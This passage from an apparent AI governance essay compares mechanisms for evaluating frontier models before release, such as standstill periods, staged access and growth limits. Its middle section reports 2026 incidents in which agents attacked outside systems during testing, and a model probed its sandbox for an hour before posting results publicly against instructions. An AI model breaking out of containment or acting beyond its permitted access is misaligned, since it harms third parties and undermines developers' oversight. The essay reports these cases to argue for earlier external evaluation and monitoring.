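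If an evaluation takes 28 days, the standstill and access during training both produce results before anyone depends on the model. The standstill delays the launch by 23 days, while access during training doesn't delay it. But with access during training, evaluators spend the first three weeks on unfinished versions and have the finished model for only the last seven days, about as long as outside evaluators usually get now. A week is short for a whole evaluation but may be enough to repeat the most important tests if the model hasn't changed much.

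Neither mechanism leaves much time for repairs. The developer gets the results two days before launch under the standstill, and on launch day with early access. If it needs ten days to fix a flaw and doesn't postpone the launch, the model will have 114 million users under the standstill, or 143 million with early access, by the time the fix is ready. A notice period should therefore allow time for repairs and retesting as well as the evaluation.

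### When the evaluation takes longer

The standstill works in the example because it lasts 30 days and the evaluation takes 28. If the evaluation took 45 days, the model would reach 214 million people before the results arrived, unless someone could pause the standstill period. Extending the standstill by 15 days would bring that number back to zero but make the total delay 38 days.

How well a standstill works also depends on when evaluators get the model. If the 30 days began when the developer filed a form, and the evaluators then waited ten days for access, even the 28-day evaluation would finish eight days after launch. By then the model would have 114 million users, the same as with staged access.

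Staged access leaves so many users with an unevaluated model because the stage ends on a set date, whether or not the evaluation is finished. If the developer agreed to keep the model with its first customers until the results arrived, the general public wouldn't have it before either evaluation was done. They would wait 21 more days for a 28-day evaluation and 38 more days for a 45-day one. Some defenders would have the model throughout, which is better than a standstill if the model is good at finding security flaws, but worse if one of those customers leaks it.

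Early access depends on knowing how long the evaluation will take. To finish a 45-day evaluation by day 7, evaluators would have to start on day −38, when the model might be quite different from the finished product. Planning also can't rule out that an evaluator will discover something on day 5 that requires a new experiment.

A growth limit never brings the number of users to zero, but it works best when an evaluation takes longer than expected. Even if the evaluation takes 45 days, the model has only 54 million users, about a tenth of the number without a rule. The limit would have to cover people who move to the new model from an older one, because otherwise the developer could switch all its existing users over at launch. A growth limit suits harms that increase with the number of users. It is less suited to preventing someone from building a weapon, since even a small group of users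 could include a person who wants to.

Two mechanisms can also make up for each other's weaknesses. If evaluators start on day −21 and a 30-day standstill begins on day 0, a 45-day evaluation ends on day 24. The developer then has six days before launch to fix what the evaluators found, and the evaluators have spent more than half their time on the finished model.

### Harm before release

All the mechanisms that begin near release miss harm that the model does while it is still inside the company. Suppose the invented model breaks into another company's network on day −10, while the developer is testing it. The table would look the same, because the model has no users yet.

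In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. By early August, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its agents attacked other companies' systems, according to Crosman (2026) in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

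OpenAI had already seen a milder example while testing a model built to work on its own for long periods. It asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. The model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already copied the method into their own entries.

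OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that examines a series of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. This is a good argument for limited internal use, though the model's mistakes reached the outside world before OpenAI found them.

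The later incidents led to larger changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack in August as evidence of growing risk. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing such a run.

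In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also said a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A review before staff use is better timed than one before launch, because staff may give the model access to real networks and confidential code. But the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, which can come before that review too. OpenAI also conducts the review itself, so outsiders rely on the company to report the result honestly.

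Institutes could avoid the problem by testing on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. METR tried this between February 16 and March 16, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents used inside those companies. The exercise delayed no launches because none depended on its results. But a model that appeared just after one assessment could run for months before the next, so a company would still need to tell evaluators when it began using a much more capable model.

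### Comparing the mechanisms

The table below compares the mechanisms on the invented release, which has a planned seven-day window and a 28-day evaluation. The numbers of days come from that example, and the other entries are judgements based on the events of 2026 and the older cases. These judgements apply to a model that stays on the developer's servers. A growth limit or a withdrawal agreement would do almost nothing once the developer had published the weights, so a standstill and access during training matter more for open-weight models.

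| Mechanism | Extra time before general release | Quality of evidence | Cost of delay | Risk of political misuse | Effect on entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day standstill | 23 days | Good, because evaluators test the finished model | 23 days for every customer | Moderate, and high if officials can stop the clock without limit | Prevents it until day 30 |
| 13 days of staged access | 13 days | Good, with some evidence from real use | 13 days for most customers | High if officials choose the first customers in private | Delays it among the public, but early customers may defend the model |
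| Access during training from day −21 | 21 days | Deep, but partly about unfinished versions and often subject to redaction | None unless evaluators find a problem | Low with private evaluators, higher if officials see trade secrets | None directly, but results can arrive before launch |
| Growth limit of 10 million users a week | None | Good for common problems in real use, poor for rare ones | Many customers wait for a place | Low if the developer applies a public rule equally | Slows it |
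| Agreed conditions for withdrawal | None | Unchanged | None unless the developer has to withdraw the model | Moderate, depending on who judges whether the conditions are met | Makes withdrawal easier if users have an acceptable substitute |
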